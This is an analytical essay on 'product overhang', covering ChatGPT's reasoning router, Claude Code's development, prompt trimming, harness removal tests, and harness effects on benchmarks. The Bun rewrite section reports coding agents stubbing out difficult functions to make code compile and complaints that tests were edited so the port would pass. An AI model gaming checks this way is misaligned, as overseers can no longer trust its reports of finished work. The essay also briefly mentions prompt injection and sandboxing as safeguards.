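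Very few people changed it. On 10 August 2025, days after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave figures for the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day (Willison (2025)).

| | Before GPT-5 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | under 1% | 7% |
| Plus users ($20 a month) | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 came with a router, software that judged each request and sent the harder ones to a reasoning model. Use of reasoning models rose at least sevenfold among free users and more than threefold among Plus users, without any of them having to learn what the model names meant. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) took the figures as a sign that large numbers of people had not been using AI fully. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes an early reviewer who wrote that a surprising number of people had never seen what AI could do because they were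 "stuck on GPT-4o". Mowshowitz agreed that GPT-5 helped, but only "somewhat".

The figures are good evidence that the default model affects what people use more than the menu of alternatives does, but they have several weaknesses as a measure of product overhang. They measure use, not whether the answers improved. They come from the first days after a much-publicised launch, when many people were trying the new model out of curiosity. The weights also changed, so a Plus user who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5's reasoning mode got a newer model as well as one that reasoned. Fortune (2025) noted that GPT-5 was several models behind a router. GPT-4o, like any weaker default model, had no overhang on a problem that only o3 could solve.

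The router also caused problems. Users complained that they couldn't tell which model had answered them, and one company founder told Fortune that good routing "feels like magic" and bad routing "feels broken". OpenAI said it had fixed faults in the routing, and it soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users. It also restored a manual choice between automatic, fast and thinking modes. Some users suspected that the router existed to steer expensive requests towards cheaper models, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes*. OpenAI had at first sharply cut paying customers' allowance of reasoning requests, which probably added to the discontent, though it later raised the limit to 3,000 messages a week.

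### Why OpenAI gave the choice back

Four months after the launch, OpenAI removed the automatic switch for most of its users. From 11 December 2025, people on the free plan and the $5-a-month Go plan received the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected reasoning from a menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* (2026) said the change was "to maximize choice". WIRED's report, republished as *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT’s Model Router System for Most Users* (2025), cited a source who said that the router had reduced the number of people who used ChatGPT each day. Reasoning models also cost more to run, and Gizmodo inferred in *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* that this was the motive.

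Slow responses are a plausible reason for people to leave. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the standard reasoning time of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that OpenAI should instead teach people not to treat speed as quality, a habit they learned from other software.

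This disagreement is about the budget in the formula. Suppose a fast answer takes five seconds and is right 60% of the time, while an answer after a minute of reasoning is right 80% of the time. A product that gives only the fast answer has an overhang of 20 points if the budget is two minutes, and none if it is ten seconds. People who leave a slow product show which budget they accept, but they choose without seeing the answer they would have got by waiting. Someone who wants to know the capital of Peru loses nothing by refusing to wait a minute, but someone with a question about a tenancy agreement may lose a good deal and may never find out. A single default will be wrong for one of them, which is the problem the router was meant to solve.

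In the January change, OpenAI meant to shorten reasoning only on the lighter settings, but it accidentally shortened it on the Extended setting too and did not restore it until 4 February. For 25 days, people who had asked for long reasoning got less of it than before from a model with the same name. This is closer to a same-weights comparison than anything about the launch of GPT-5, but OpenAI published no scores showing how much the answers suffered.

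Plus and Pro subscribers lost automatic switching on 14 September 2026. Since June, the menu had let subscribers choose how much reasoning they wanted, on a scale that began with Instant, Medium and High, so they no longer had to know the difference between o3 and 4o. ChatGPT Business still has a setting that lets the product add reasoning automatically, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

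The new menu makes the same-weights test much easier to apply. OpenAI says GPT-6 Sol powers every level from Instant to Extra High, and the free plan's "Think" button uses GPT-5.6 Luna, which is also that plan's default model. If each name stands for one set of weights, a tester could give Luna the same hard questions with and without the button. Any improvement would count as product overhang if users would accept the delay. Comparing o3 with GPT-4o in 2025 could not have shown this, because they were different models.

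Comparisons between published scores and everyday experience should also account for reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reported results at high reasoning effort, which it described as "the upper bound of what a user might experience" in ChatGPT. A free user who keeps the default settings will usually get less than that.

### What a conversation can carry

Chat suits people who don't yet know exactly what they want. Schulman said ChatGPT succeeded partly because users "can get to what they want by going back and forth". Someone drafting a difficult letter can reject the first version, explain what was wrong with the tone and try again. Each reply is short enough to check, and a mistake does no harm until the user acts on it. An agent that sent the letter after the first draft would be a worse product for this task, however good its model.

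The same arrangement works badly when a task has many steps. Suppose someone wants to check forty invoices against a company's payment records and correct the records. A plain chat product can read the invoices. Since February 2026 ChatGPT has accepted 20 files in one message, up from 10, and its reasoning mode can take in 128,000 tokens. But the user has to find the files, upload them in batches, read the list of errors and type each correction into the accounting system. If the user leaves, the work stops. A stronger model would find more of the errors, but the user would still have to enter every correction.

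In 2026 OpenAI made it possible to send an email and get help booking a restaurant table from within a ChatGPT conversation. For longer tasks it introduced ChatGPT Work, a separate product built on an agent, on 9 July. Work can use files and connected applications to produce a finished spreadsheet or report, and the user approves important actions along the way. A week after the launch, the desktop app began to show Chat and Work side by side, with Chat for "quick questions and conversational help" and Work for completing tasks "end to end". Since late August, Work has also been able to act on some websites that require the user to sign in, for example to book an appointment at a licensing office.

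The split suggests that OpenAI thought its models could do more than a conversation let them. To measure how much more, a tester would need a model that is available in both Chat and Work, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The newest models may not be suitable, because on 17 November OpenAI added GPT-6.2 Astra to Work without changing the choice of models in Chat. The tester would give both products the invoice task and a budget that limits how many minutes the user may spend helping. Chat would almost certainly fail with a limit of five minutes, but it might succeed with a whole afternoon, since a patient user can do by hand everything that the agent's tools do. On a question about a single invoice, the two products should do about equally well, and Chat would probably answer sooner.

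## What did coding assistants hide before Claude Code?

In 2024 many programmers used language models through a chat window. They copied a faulty function out of their editor, pasted it into ChatGPT or Claude, copied the answer back, ran the program and pasted in the next error message. The other common tool was autocomplete, which was what Boris Cherny was used to when he joined Anthropic in September 2024. He told The Pragmatic Engineer's *Building Claude Code with Boris Cherny* (2026) that he had "no idea that it could just make a working pull request". (A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer proposes for a shared project.)

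A colleague rejected Cherny's first pull request because he had written it by hand, and sent him to Clyde, an in-house tool that took about 40 seconds to start and did not run the model as an agent. Cherny spent half a day learning its settings, after which it produced a working pull request on the first attempt. If he remembers this correctly, a model of that time could already write a complete change, and he could not have seen this with an autocomplete tool. But this was a single success, and he might have got the same result from half a day of copying and pasting in a chat window.

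Before Claude Code, some programmers already had more than autocomplete and chat. Latent Space credits Aider, an independent tool, with an early success in the terminal, and Yang and colleagues published SWE-agent in 2024. The size of the overhang therefore depends on which of these products a programmer used.

### A question about music

Cherny wrote a small chat program to learn how Anthropic's API worked. He put it in the terminal to avoid building a user interface. He used "the same API that everyone else has access to", so an outside developer could have written it.

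Cherny then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet one tool, bash, which he adapted from an example in Anthropic's documentation. He asked the model to read a file, and it did. Then he asked what music he was listening to. The model wrote a short script to look up the current song in his music player, using AppleScript, a language for controlling programs on a Mac. Cherny told Platformer that he didn't know AppleScript and wouldn't have thought of answering the question with code.

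Although it involved only one question, this episode comes closer to passing the same-weights test than anything else in Claude Code's history, because Cherny's only change was to add a tool. In a chat window, the user would have had to run the script by hand.

The second tool let the model edit files. Cherny gave the prototype to his team after about two days, and the next day he found an engineer writing code with it. According to Versolexis's transcript of Lenny's Podcast, from February 2026, his first announcement to the wider company got only two likes, because his colleagues expected a coding tool to be a sophisticated editor.

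Anthropic released a version of Claude Code to its engineers in November 2024. Orosz reported that about 20% of them used it on the first day and 50% by the fifth. Cherny recalls that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, saw the usage chart and asked him whether he was forcing people to use it. The company considered keeping the tool internal, but released a public preview in February 2025 and the full product in May.

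The table lists these dates alongside the models of the time. The last column gives Cherny's estimates of how much of his code the tool wrote.

| Date | Claude Code | Model | Share of Cherny's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | Prototype, then internal release | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not given |
| February 2025 | Public preview | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10–20% |
| May 2025 | General release | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | about 30% |
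| November 2025 | In general use | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% |

### Was it an overhang?

The argument for calling this a pure overhang is that if the model stayed the same and engineers adopted the new tool at once, the old tools must have been limiting what the model could do.

The model may not have stayed the same, because Anthropic released a second Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. It solved 49.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, up from 33.4%, according to figures quoted by Latent Space. Orosz dates the first Claude Code prototype to two months before the November release, which puts it before this upgrade. But Cherny told Lenny's Podcast that he spent a month on other prototypes and a month on model training before he started on Claude Code, which would put it after. Either way, the upgrade was already out when use rose from 20% to 50% in five days, so better weights probably don't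 explain that rise. Recommendations from colleagues and free access for Anthropic's staff probably each explain part of it.

How the engineers used the tool is more informative than how many of them used it. Cherny told Lightcone that he used it to run git, which tracks versions of a project, and that others used it to manage servers. The first use for actual coding was probably writing unit tests, small programs that each check one part of a larger one. Mistakes there did little damage, and he says the model was still "pretty bad at it". The quick uptake is therefore good evidence of an overhang in command-line chores, but much weaker evidence that the model could already do most of an engineer's programming.

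Anthropic got its 49% on the benchmark with a deliberately minimal harness of a prompt, a bash tool and a file-editing tool. Cherny's prototype had the same two kinds of tool. The October model could therefore do more than "fancy autocomplete". But it also failed on about half of the problems, all of which human reviewers had judged solvable. An engineer who relied on such an agent would have had to check every repair and discard about half of them. This may be why Cherny remembers the model both as ready for a new product and as "not very good yet".

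Independent developers had noticed the same opportunity. On 28 December 2024, the open-source agent OpenHands ranked third on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard using the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Anthropic's entry with the same model ranked ninth, according to *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024). The rankings don't show how much each team spent per problem, and a team can tune its harness to a public benchmark. Still, OpenHands was available two months before the public could try Claude Code. Cherny's remark that "no one has built the product" is more accurate for the polished commercial tools he had in mind than for everything a determined programmer could install.

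### Why it took outsiders longer

People outside Anthropic got Claude Code on the same day as a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, was mostly about the model. That day, the independent developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that Claude Code could run tests as well as change code, which he thought made it "extremely powerful".

Most programmers were slower to take up Claude Code. Cherny said on Lenny's Podcast that it "was not initially a hit" and that people needed many months to understand what it was. He named Opus 4, released in May, as the first turning point. Orosz reported that usage grew more than tenfold in the three months after that.

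Slow adoption is weaker evidence against an overhang than it looks, because people can be slow to use a product that works. Claude Code cost its active users about $6 a day in early 2025, according to Latent Space, or about $132 over 22 working days. That was more than six times the $20 monthly price of Cursor, a popular AI editor. Claude Code also ran in a terminal, which many programmers dislike. In May, Anthropic added versions that worked inside VS Code and the JetBrains editors, so some of the later growth may have come from people who had been waiting for them.

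Still, the early models needed a lot of supervision. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu, the product's manager, said that with Claude 3.7 Sonnet she read every permission request carefully, often refused, and asked whether the model had checked particular files. A tool that needs this much attention saves little time on a large task, even if it is very useful for a small one.

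### How much credit does the product deserve?

Cherny's estimates of his own code help roughly separate the effects of the model and the harness, since they follow one person using one product. In May 2025, Claude Code wrote about 30% of his code, and he still used Cursor for most of it. By November, Claude Code wrote all of it. He told The Pragmatic Engineer that the switch was "instant" when he began using Opus 4.5, before its public release. The harness can't have changed much in so short a time, so the new model probably caused this last jump. He described a similar pattern among other users to an audience in Paris, saying that each new model made the tool better and more people adopted it, according to Station F's *I have not written a single line of code since November* (2026).

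But Opus 4.5 couldn't have written all of his code through a tool that only completes lines. The gain required both the model and the product, like the 12 points in the four-cell table that appeared only when the two were combined. For command-line chores in late 2024, nearly all of the gain came from the product. The product also made it possible for a model to write most of an engineer's code, and later models made that reliable enough to use. We can't be more exact without figures for the two missing cells of the table.

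The estimates are also shaky. Cherny put the February 2025 share at 10% in one interview and 20% in another. In 2025 he also told Latent Space that Claude had written about 80% of Claude Code's code, which is hard to reconcile with his later figure of 30% for his own code that May. Perhaps his colleagues relied on the tool more than he did. But he gave the high figure when he was introducing a new product, and the low ones a year later, when he was describing how fast the models had improved.

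Cherny runs the product he is describing, and most of what we know about its beginnings comes from him. Casey Newton, who interviewed him for Platformer, discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. More independent evidence came much later, in January 2026, when *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Microsoft's major engineering teams had widely adopted Claude Code, although Microsoft sells a competing assistant, GitHub Copilot. At about the same time, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Claude Code wrote 4% of the public changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Both findings confirm that programmers came to like the tool. But programmers had Opus 4.5 by then, so neither is evidence of what Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have done for them in 2024.

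### Building for the next model

The team didn't expect Claude Code to suit most programmers at first. Cherny told Latent Space that if they had wanted broad appeal straight away, they would have built an editor like Cursor. They wanted an earlier-stage product that might become big in a year or so, as the models improved. He likewise advises founders to build for the model they expect in six months. In *Boris Cherny* (2026), a summary of his Lenny's Podcast interview, he warns that this is "going to be uncomfortable", because the product won't fit its market well until that model arrives.

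Building for the next model is mostly a way to prevent a future overhang. Suppose that today's model can write a complete new feature 10% of the time in the best agent known, and that the next model will manage it 60% of the time. An autocomplete tool can't do this with either model, so its overhang is 10 points today and will jump to 60 when the next model comes out. A company that already sells the agent will have no overhang then, but until then its product will fail at this task nine times out of ten. Claude Code was viable in the meantime because it was already useful for smaller jobs.

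The bet can also fail if the expected ability arrives late or a competitor releases a simpler product first. Most of the prototypes Cherny built in his first month at Anthropic never shipped, and we hear much less about those. His team also had an advantage over most founders, who have to guess from the outside what future models will do. Wu told Willison that people across Anthropic meet often to discuss what the next generation of models should be able to do.

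### From code to other work

Cherny built Claude Code with only software engineers in mind, but other people soon used it too. In May 2025 he found a data scientist at the office running it in a terminal to analyse a database, having worked out how to install the tool and the software it depends on. Other users had it help them grow tomato plants, analyse their own genomes or recover wedding photos from a damaged hard drive. Cherny calls this "latent demand". When people put up with an awkward product to get something done, he takes it as a sign that they need a better one.

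These cases are clearer examples of product overhang than the coding ones, because the model and the harness could already do the work, at least some of the time, and the main obstacle was having to use a terminal.

In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, which put the same kind of agent as Claude Code into its desktop application. A small team built it in about ten days, largely with Claude Code. Cherny told Lenny's Podcast that Cowork, unlike Claude Code, was "immediately a hit", though he gave no figures. The interface probably explains much of its success, since the underlying agent was nearly a year old. But Opus 4.5, released only two months earlier, may also have helped, as may Claude Code's fame, which was enough to attract people who had never programmed.

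The terminal had also kept out the people least able to recognise a dangerous command, so closing this overhang safely required new safeguards as well as an easier interface. Cowork runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's own. Anthropic also added protection against deletion after a user accidentally removed files, Nolan reports. Both products remain vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in something it reads, such as a web page.

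The independent developer Peter Steinberger had a similar idea before Cowork came out. In November 2025 he published the open-source agent now known as OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own computer, takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and can use models from several companies. Steinberger didn't train a model for it, so anything people could do with it but not in a chat window was something existing models could already do with the right tools. However, its popularity isn't a measure of how often it succeeded, and many users gave it access to private files and accounts that a more cautious company would have restricted.

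Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in mid-2026, removed a different obstacle. Someone normally has to start each task in Claude Code, but a whole team can give Claude Tag standing instructions in the messaging service Slack. For example, someone can tell it once to watch a channel for bug reports, propose a fix for each and notify the engineer who last worked on that code. Wu told Willison that an internal version now produces 65% of her product engineering team's pull requests, while Claude Code remains better for the most complex tasks.

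That percentage is hard to interpret as a measure of overhang. Many of these pull requests may be small repairs, and some would otherwise have come from Claude Code. The team had also begun using Claude Fable, a new model that Wu called a "step change". Use by non-programmers is better evidence of overhang. Anthropic's marketing staff can ask Claude Tag about a feature, and it copies the code, runs the program and sends back a recording of the feature in use. Claude Code could probably have done much of this, but the marketing staff would first have had to open a terminal, get the code and know what to ask for.

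## When does a product built for an older model hold back a newer one?

Claude Code and Cowork added features that earlier products lacked, such as a tool for running commands or an interface outside the terminal. But a product can also limit its model through something its developers added. Boris Cherny calls this "hobbling". In a July 2026 interview, he said that often "the product gets in the way", as The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter* reports.

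Developers usually hobble a model by accident. They add an instruction, an example or a tool because their current model keeps making some mistake, and the addition helps. A later model may not make that mistake, but the addition usually stays in the product. It may then only waste tokens. The addition counts as hobbling only if it keeps the new model from doing something the model would otherwise do well.

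These invented pass rates show why hobbling is easy to overlook.

| | Full instructions | Short instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | 40% |
| Newer model | 68% | 75% |

The full instructions raise the older model's pass rate by 10 points and lower the newer model's by 7. A company that upgrades the model without changing the instructions will see its pass rate rise from 50% to 68%. It will probably be pleased, and its users will have no reason to complain, since none has seen the version with the short instructions, which succeeds 75% of the time. If the short instructions are the best that anyone knows of, the product overhang with the new model is 7 points.

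### Claude Code's shorter prompt

By July 2026 Anthropic had cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80% for its newest models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Older models still get the full version. Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team explained the reasons to Willison.

Examples made up much of what they cut. An example shows a model what a good result looks like, but the model may also copy details that don't suit the task. Suppose a prompt contains a sample plan with three steps. Imitating it will help a model that plans badly, but may lead a model that plans well to squeeze a ten-step job into three steps. Shihipar said that models from around the time of Opus 4 needed many examples, but newer ones were "more creative than the examples we gave".

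The team also removed many prohibitions. Shihipar said Claude follows prohibitions very strictly, which causes trouble when one conflicts with a user's later request. For example, if the product forbids comments in code and the user asks for a well-commented file, the model has two conflicting instructions and no explanation of why the first one exists. The team now tries to give the model more background and fewer hard rules.

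Wu's example was an instruction to always verify changes to the front end, the part of an application that users see. This is usually good advice, but if someone asks only for a quick change to the words on a button, starting the whole application to check it wastes time. Wu said that several instructions were correct about 90% of the time, but the model receives them every time. The new wording adds a reason. Claude should run the application after larger changes because tests of the server alone can't fully show what the user will experience. Wu wasn't satisfied with this version either, because "larger" is vague and small changes may need testing too.

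Whether such a rule is worth keeping depends on the model. Suppose that 90 of every 100 changes need a check, and that an older model would skip half of those checks without the rule. The rule "always verify" then prevents 45 unchecked changes but adds 10 unnecessary checks. If a newer model would skip only 2 of the 90, the same rule prevents 2 unchecked changes and still adds 10 unnecessary checks. A company might accept those 2 unchecked changes on a page of help text but not on a payment form.

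Dropping the rule means relying on the model's judgement. Willison pointed out that this fails when a product sends easy tasks to cheaper models. Wu said this is why Claude Code now has a different system prompt for each model.

Neither Wu nor Shihipar gave scores for the shorter prompt. According to OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.6, which Willison quotes, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and lowered costs by 33–67% in a sample of the company's internal coding tests. This suggests that the longer prompts were holding the model back, but it doesn't show whether they had ever helped an older one. The best evidence for such a reversal is still Fan and colleagues' experiment. Special tools helped a small model a great deal and slightly hindered a large one, though those models differed in size, not generation.

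The Claude Code team also removed the product's special search tools and lets the model search with ordinary typed commands. Wu thinks the model could do without the file-editing tool too, and a team that looked only at pass rates might have removed it. The Claude Code team kept it because it lets the product show each change to the user and ask for approval.

### The removal test

Developers can find out which parts of a harness a new model still needs by taking them out. According to The AI Corner, Cherny's team deletes the whole prompt, watches where the model fails, and restores only the lines that fix those failures. An engineer at Anthropic who tried a similarly radical cut on a different harness couldn't match the original's performance, or tell which of the missing parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. A careful version of the test would go like this:

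1. Run the product unchanged on a fixed set of tasks, several times, to see how much the results vary by chance.
2. Delete one instruction, example or tool, and run the same tasks again.
3. If the results get worse by more than chance would explain, read the failed runs and restore only what would have prevented the failures. Otherwise leave the part out.
4. When every part has had its turn, run the product without any of the parts that seemed unnecessary.
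5. Repeat all of this for each new model.

The fourth step is there because two instructions can do the same job. For example, one instruction may be to run the tests before finishing, and another may be never to report success without evidence. Deleting either may change nothing because the other still works, but deleting both may do real damage.

The Anthropic engineer's harness built whole applications from a short request. A planner wrote a specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator used the finished application and reported faults. All three were Claude with different instructions. With Opus 4.5, the generator worked on one feature at a time and the evaluator checked each one. After Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer stopped splitting the work by feature, and the new model coded coherently for more than two hours. The engineer kept the planner because the model built applications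 with fewer features without it, and kept the evaluator but had it check the work only at the end. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

The engineer judged these results mostly by reading logs and trying individual applications, so they are more useful as an example of the method than as a measure of its benefits. They do show that parts of one harness can become outdated at different times.

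Some outdated parts of a product become unnecessary without making a newer model's work worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared the limit of its context window, so Anthropic's harness periodically cleared the window and started again from written notes. Opus 4.5 didn't wrap up early, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets "dead weight" for that model. The post doesn't report that the resets made Opus 4.5's work worse.

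### What the removal test can miss

Rare failures are the main difficulty. Suppose an instruction prevents a mistake that would otherwise happen once in 1,000 sessions. If a team deletes the instruction and runs 200 tests, the chance of seeing the mistake is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. The team would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance. If the product handles a million sessions a day, users will encounter the mistake about 1,000 times a day.

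Some failures don't affect whether the task succeeds. Wu said users dislike it when Claude Code tells them to go to sleep, or stops after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue. The team writes tests for these habits as complaints come in, but she acknowledged that the tests don't cover everything.

Safety rules need separate tests. A rule against deleting files without permission won't raise a score that counts only repaired bugs. Removing it might even raise the score, since the agent would stop less often to ask. A developer should test such a rule with situations designed to provoke the dangerous action, and shouldn't delete it just because ordinary tasks go well without it. For serious risks, it is safer to limit the agent's access than to depend on instructions, because the limit holds whatever the model does. Rahul Sengottuvelu, chief technology officer of the financial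 software company Ramp, told Cherny in Anthropic's *Building for the model that doesn't exist yet* that Ramp gives its agents read-only keys to some systems, which don't let them change data.

Some developers do the opposite and add rules over time. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani recommends adding a permanent rule, such as "never comment out tests", after every mistake an agent makes. This helps a team learn from its failures, but the rules pile up, and after a few models nobody may know which ones still matter. A team could get the benefit of both habits by saving the failed task alongside each new rule. When a new model comes out, the team can rerun that task without the rule, which is a much better test of a rare failure than 200 ordinary tasks.

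### Evidence from outside Anthropic

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a harness gets better for the model it already has as developers keep adding to it. The researchers tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding harness from the Chinese company Alibaba. They ran every release with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on their own server so that its weights could not change. Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with a limit of ten minutes per attempt.

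The share of bugs repaired did not improve by a statistically significant amount over the 35 releases, and some early versions did better than their successors. The later versions used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Releases with many new features tended to repair somewhat more bugs but used more resources. Releases made up mostly of fixes used more tokens without repairing more bugs. The researchers also traced some declines in quality to particular changes that had all passed the project's automatic checks.

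With 100 attempts per release, two equally good versions could easily differ by several points, so a small improvement may have gone undetected. Some of the work may also have gone into things that bug repairs don't measure, such as security or ease of use. The ten-minute limit may have counted against later versions if their extra tool calls took longer.

The study is good evidence that a harness can grow a lot without helping its model. It isn't direct evidence that an old harness holds back a new model, because the researchers didn't test that combination. Qwen Code's developers may have been adapting later releases to newer Qwen models, which might have benefited more than the one in the study.

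The web hosting company Vercel reports that removing tools improved an agent it had built to answer employees' questions about company data by writing database queries. Other accounts say the agent went from 15 tools to 2, but the code in Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools* lists 17 before the change, including tools for searching the database's structure, planning a query and checking its syntax. The new version could only run typed commands and send queries to the database. Both versions used Opus 4.5.

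On five test questions, the old agent succeeded four times and the new one five times. The average time fell from 275 seconds to 77, and token use fell by 37%. One extra success in five could easily be luck. The time saved is more convincing, though much of it comes from a single question on which the old agent ran for 724 seconds and 100 steps before failing. Vercel also reports that the old agent averaged about 12 steps per question. That average can't include the failure, because 100 steps on one of five questions would make it at least 20.

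A much larger test by Mak and colleagues, in which strong models did better with typed commands than with 60 special tools, makes Vercel's result more believable. But Vercel points out that the change worked because its data files were already well documented, so the new agent could look up what each figure meant and how the tables fitted together. Vercel warns that with badly named and undocumented tables, the result would be "faster bad queries".

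### The Bun rewrite

New models still need developers to do more than remove restrictions built for older ones. The rewrite of Bun, the program that runs Claude Code, is often described as a case where developers mainly had to let the model work. Bun had more than 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted it in Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

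Accounts differ on which model rewrote Bun in Rust. The AI Corner and Envisioning credit Opus 5, while Fortune (2026) credits Opus 4.8 and says the rewrite took six days. Sumner's first-hand account, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), should settle the matter. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for "much of" the rewrite, which took 11 days. He merged the result on 14 May, more than two months before Anthropic released Opus 5. Another model, possibly Opus 4.8, may have done some of the rest.

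The AI Corner reports that a Bun engineer had tried the same task on each new model and that earlier ones failed outright. If so, the gain came at least partly from better weights, and deleting instructions would not have got the same result from an older model. But the harness had changed too. Claude Code had recently gained "dynamic workflows", in which Claude directs many other copies of itself, and Sumner writes that he would otherwise have had to build his own harness.

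Cherny described the rewrite as "one prompt", but Sumner's account contradicts this. Sumner spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, tried the method on three files, and then ran about 50 workflows. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Two copies reviewed each piece of code another had written, with instructions to look for faults. Sumner watched the output for most of the 11 days and had Claude change the workflows when something went wrong. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. He estimates that the rewrite would have taken three engineers a year.

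He also gave Fable several prohibitions, which worked. Within minutes of starting, some copies of Claude ran commands that interfered with the others' files, so he banned those commands. Later, some copies got code to compile by replacing the difficult functions with empty ones, so he had the reviewers reject long excuses for workarounds. The first rule informs the model that other agents are working on the same files, which even a better model would need to know. The second corrects a bad habit, so the next model may not need it.

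Bun's tests were probably as important as the workflows. Its developers had written them in TypeScript, so the same tests could check the program in either language. On one system they made almost 1.4 million separate checks. Every failure gave the agents something specific to fix, and the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Cherny said in the July interview that giving Claude a way to check its work is "probably the single most important thing" that people get wrong, according to Daring Fireball's *Boris Cherny on Trying to Get Claude Code to Rewrite the Claude App* (2026).

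Sumner lists 19 faults that the rewrite introduced and the tests missed, all since fixed. heise's *AI Porting* reports complaints from other programmers that some old tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but that doesn't rule out editing them.

### What is worth building?

If a new model can make part of a harness useless within months, a company should treat that part as a short-lived investment. Suppose a tool costs $60,000 to build and saves $10,000 a month, so it pays for itself after six months. If a new model makes it unnecessary after four, the company has lost $20,000, and someone still has to remove the tool. A simpler version that cost $15,000 and saved as much would have paid for itself in six weeks.

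Ramp has come to a similar view from experience. Sengottuvelu said his engineers keep removing parts of their harnesses because the model has "outgrown" them. His colleague Austin Ray expects work that makes today's model perform well to become "technical debt really quickly", slowing down later changes. So they prefer to build for a future model. But Sengottuvelu also said the product has to work today, or Ramp won't have a business. A harness that becomes useless in four months may still be worth building if it wins customers in the meantime.

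Other parts keep their value for longer because they supply something no model can work out for itself. Vercel's documentation explains what the company's figures mean, Bun's tests define what the program should do, and Ramp's keys determine what an agent may access. A better model can make more use of all these. A company's engineers should usually give them priority over detailed instructions on how to do the work.

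Companies can also make the short-lived parts easier to replace. Anthropic's Managed Agents service separates the session record, the harness and the environment where code runs, so a developer can change one without rebuilding the others. Anthropic sells this service, so it has an interest in persuading firms not to build their own. A company that uses several models has more to maintain, because a harness that suits one model may not suit another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found no harness that led consistently across seven models.

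The Anthropic engineer who removed parts for Opus 4.6 doesn't expect harness work to disappear. The engineer thinks a stronger model makes some parts unnecessary but also makes harder tasks possible, and that these tasks need new parts. Bun's workflows fit this description. If so, companies would have to keep rebuilding their harnesses, which would matter less if rebuilding took less work. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a system in which a coding agent revises its own instructions and tools based on the results of its attempts, so that the harness can keep up with new models. Such a system still needs tasks whose results can be judged reliably, and Wu told an audience member at Willison's event that customers take a long time to build good ones.

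## How much of a benchmark score comes from the harness?

Companies usually publish a benchmark score under the name of a model, although the score also depends on the harness. Two papers from 2026 disagree about how much the harness contributes. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the harness often matters more than the model when the tasks are long and the models are about equally good. Yangze Liu and Zhongyi Han state their conclusion in the title of their paper, *What Does a Harness Buy? Tokens, Mostly*.

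If Zhang and colleagues are right, many commercial agents probably fall well short of what their models could do in a better harness, whereas Liu and Han's view implies that most agents already get about as much out of a model as their rivals do.

### The case for the harness

A model sees only what the harness sends it, including any record of earlier steps and any error messages. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that reliability over many steps is a property of the harness. In their view, a better model makes fewer mistakes but doesn't improve how the system responds to them.

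The last claim is doubtful. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li and colleagues examined 192 reported failures. The models began responding to 180 of them without prompting from the harness. What happened after the harness reported a failure depended mostly on the model.

Zhang and colleagues also point to public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in a standard harness called SEAL. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, and it reached 55.4% in Claude Code. Changing the harness moved its score by 9.5 points, while the six models' scores in SEAL spanned only 4.9 points. But these figures come from a leaderboard page by the company Morph. Different teams built the two harnesses, and with only one score from each, we can't tell how much of the gap is luck.

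For a more controlled test, the researchers chose three models close together on a coding leaderboard and wrote three harnesses. The minimal one didn't shorten the agent's history, retry failed tool calls or check the work. The improved one shortened the context, simplified the tool descriptions and retried failed calls. The full one also checked every step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. Each model attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice in each harness. The table gives the average percentage of tasks passed.

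| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

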